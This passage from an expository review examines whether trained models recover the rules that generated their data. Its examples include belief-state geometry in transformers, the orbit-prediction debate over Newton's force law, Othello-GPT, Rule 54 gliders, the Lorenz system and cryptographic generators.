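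They also did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. An attention head processes earlier symbols in parallel, so it can't apply the update one symbol at a time. The researchers modified the update equations to allow for this, and the modified theory predicted the attention patterns and the shapes in the activations in detail.

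A network that updates beliefs needs transition probabilities in some form, but they may be those of a different generator from the one that produced the data. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent beliefs about the smallest hidden Markov model that produces the same data. For the program that compares coin tosses, that model has one state and a fair coin, so their theory predicts that a network would not recover the program's memory of the last toss.

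Later tests use less artificial settings. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trains a transformer on two hidden processes that influence each other and finds a separate belief about each, with an R² of at least 0.992 after 50,000 training steps. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) examines language models given sequences from a hidden Markov model in their context. Its baselines are predictors that use only the most recent symbols, like the six-entry table.

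*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tests text that is closer to ordinary language. A teacher model wrote the text while a hidden variable, which moved among eight states arranged in a ring, steered its output. A student model trained on this text tracked the hidden state, but less precisely than an ideal observer with access to the teacher. Most of the student's accuracy didn't depend on knowing the ring. A control model that had seen all eight states just as often, but not their order, could also identify the active state after enough text. The student's R² was only about 0.08 higher. The paper attributes that difference to knowledge of how one state limits the next, which is the only part of the result that concerns the generator's rule.

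### Orbits without a law of gravity

The best-known evidence against recovery comes from a study of planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses and could predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the two bodies' masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's force law.

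A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets, and their positions were recorded at regular intervals, for a total of 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, the model's R² was above 0.9999. Compared with a baseline that assumes the planet stays where it is, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

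The researchers then tested what the model had learned by training it further on 100 small new tasks. Each task had 100 training examples, and the correct answer was a simple function of the true physical state. A model that organises orbits by their physical state should give similar answers for similar states, but this model often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

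In another test, they trained the model further to output the force on a planet. For our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also had it predict the strength of the force in a large set of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit those predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, so the force didn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that averaged the two training examples with the most similar true state.

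The comparison method had the advantage of receiving the masses. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass can barely be inferred from its orbit when the sun is much heavier, because it cancels out of the equation of motion. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from every test orbit in the training data. In the test on our solar system, they also rescaled the forces so that the masses dropped out. The model then needed only the direction of the sun and the inverse square of the distance, but it still did badly. They found similar results in systems of two bodies with similar masses.

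In a smaller test, three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, received a planet's positions and ten of its 450 force values, but were not told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other values were poor too.

### Ellipses or forces?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to choices in the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as distant ones, so the network has to learn from data which positions lie close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned the layout of the bins only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, so it couldn't measure distances reliably enough to compute a force that depends on them.

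They therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves and added noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, the measurements of the ellipse, such as its length and width, could be read almost perfectly from the activations (R² about 0.998), and the forces less accurately (about 0.9). With two positions, the forces could be read more accurately (about 0.999) than the ellipse measurements (about 0.9).

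A short calculation shows why two positions favour forces. For a small time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 · (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration · Δt²

Suppose a planet orbits the sun in a circle of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1. In one time step of Δt = 0.2, it moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199) in the next step. The sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimals. A network that is given only two positions has to add this correction, which is proportional to the force.

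However, the networks with the longer view predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many noisy points is more reliable than calculating a force from two. Ranking these networks by accuracy would therefore put the one that represents Newton's forces last. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

Their reply explains part of the failure but doesn't refute the broader point. They used a simpler data set, with one planet, a sun of fixed mass and one time interval. They also used linear regression to look for forces, which requires knowing in advance what to look for. Vafa and colleagues instead tested whether the model could use the physical state on a new task.

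The "true rule" is also in some doubt. Vafa and colleagues say they simulated their data with Newton's laws, but according to their appendix, they computed each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time without calculating a force. For a single planet and its sun, the two methods produce the same orbit. A network that fits ellipses would be closer to the program that generated the data than one that computes forces. This doesn't account for the five different laws, since a network that consistently fits ellipses could still have learned one formula for the force from examples.

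More recent work adds knowledge of physics to the training. Christou and Dube (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, found that also training a model on angular momentum improved its forecasts of planetary motion. But being able to read a physical quantity more accurately from a model does not guarantee better long forecasts. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) reports that unconstrained models often fail when someone changes a physical parameter, much as the two coin programs differ only when someone changes the coin. Models passed such tests when the researchers built some physical structure into them.

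### Othello-GPT

The debate about orbits repeated an earlier one about the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games and read the board position from its activations. Many people took this as proof that the network had a model of the world. In 2024, a group on LessWrong argued that the network computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb.

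Vafa and colleagues' results on Othello fit both views. Over 99% of their transformer's top choices were legal moves. When they trained a network further to output the board, the boards it produced often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. Yet the earlier training on moves raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% at telling whether black or white had more discs. It had learned a great deal about the board, but it may not have learned all of it or used the rules of the game to do so.

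### Moving patterns in Rule 54

A model can also learn things that the generator doesn't contain. Under Rule 54, a cell keeps its value if both its neighbours are 0 and flips otherwise. A row that repeats 0001 becomes one that repeats 1011, then 0100, then 1110, and then 0001 again. Small irregularities in such backgrounds, called gliders, travel along the row and interact when they collide.

A network with too few layers to apply the rule 64 times can still predict the row 64 steps later fairly well. It can copy the regular background, which repeats every four steps, and work out where the gliders end up from their types, their speeds and the results of their collisions. A description of all this is much longer than the rule.

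The direct predictors in Finzi and colleagues' Rule 54 experiment apparently learned this. Networks that wrote out every fourth row then overtook them, and the total description length dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned the simple rule.

The drop fits that explanation, but these networks may not have found the rule for a single step. After four steps, a cell depends on nine starting cells, so a table with 512 cases would predict each written row as well as the single-step rule would. For eight steps, the table would need 131,072 cases, which may help explain why writing out every eighth row gave no advantage. The networks also had the intermediate rows to learn from, so they differed from the direct predictors in more than compute.

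The length of a generator's rule doesn't reliably show how much there is to learn. Each of these automata is specified by a single number from 0 to 255. Yet in the same experiment, networks made no progress on 48 steps of Rule 30, learned Rule 15 quickly and with little epiplexity, and kept finding more structure in Rule 54.

Sometimes a network learns something other than the rule because the rule would not help it predict. The Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, produce chaotic paths that trace a butterfly shape. Finzi and colleagues asked a network to predict the state so far ahead that any error in the starting point would have grown by a factor of about 10¹³. The starting values were accurate only to one part in 1,024, too coarse to determine the state that far ahead. The network's loss was nearly the same with the starting point as without it, but its predictions reproduced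 the butterfly. It had learned where the system spends its time, which is hard to see from the equations.

### A model that knows nothing about a cryptographic generator

Once a cryptographic generator's seed is fixed, the true probability that any given output bit is 1 is either 0 or 1. A model that assigns every bit a probability of one half does not match these probabilities, but its loss is excellent by the usual standard, which compares a model with its efficient competitors.

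The model doesn't track the hidden state either. A few hundred bits of output are almost certainly enough for an observer with unlimited computation to identify a 128-bit seed, and the ideal belief state then gives that seed a probability of nearly 1. An efficient observer can't extract this information. "As far as the data reveal it" therefore means completely for the unlimited observer and practically not at all for the efficient one. This difference doesn't arise with three hidden states, because either observer can calculate the ideal belief.

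The model contains none of the rule, as the tiny epiplexity in Theorem 9 implies. A model that stored the generator's complete code but not the seed would have practically the same loss. So on this data, a model's loss is no evidence of whether it has learned the rule, even if that loss is one bit per symbol. With weak generators, transformers did track part of the hidden state, but mainly by using repeating digits rather than by running the generator.

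Printing the seed at the start of the sequence would distinguish the two models. The model that stores the code could compute every later bit, if it had enough layers or could write out its steps. The other would still give each bit a probability of one half.
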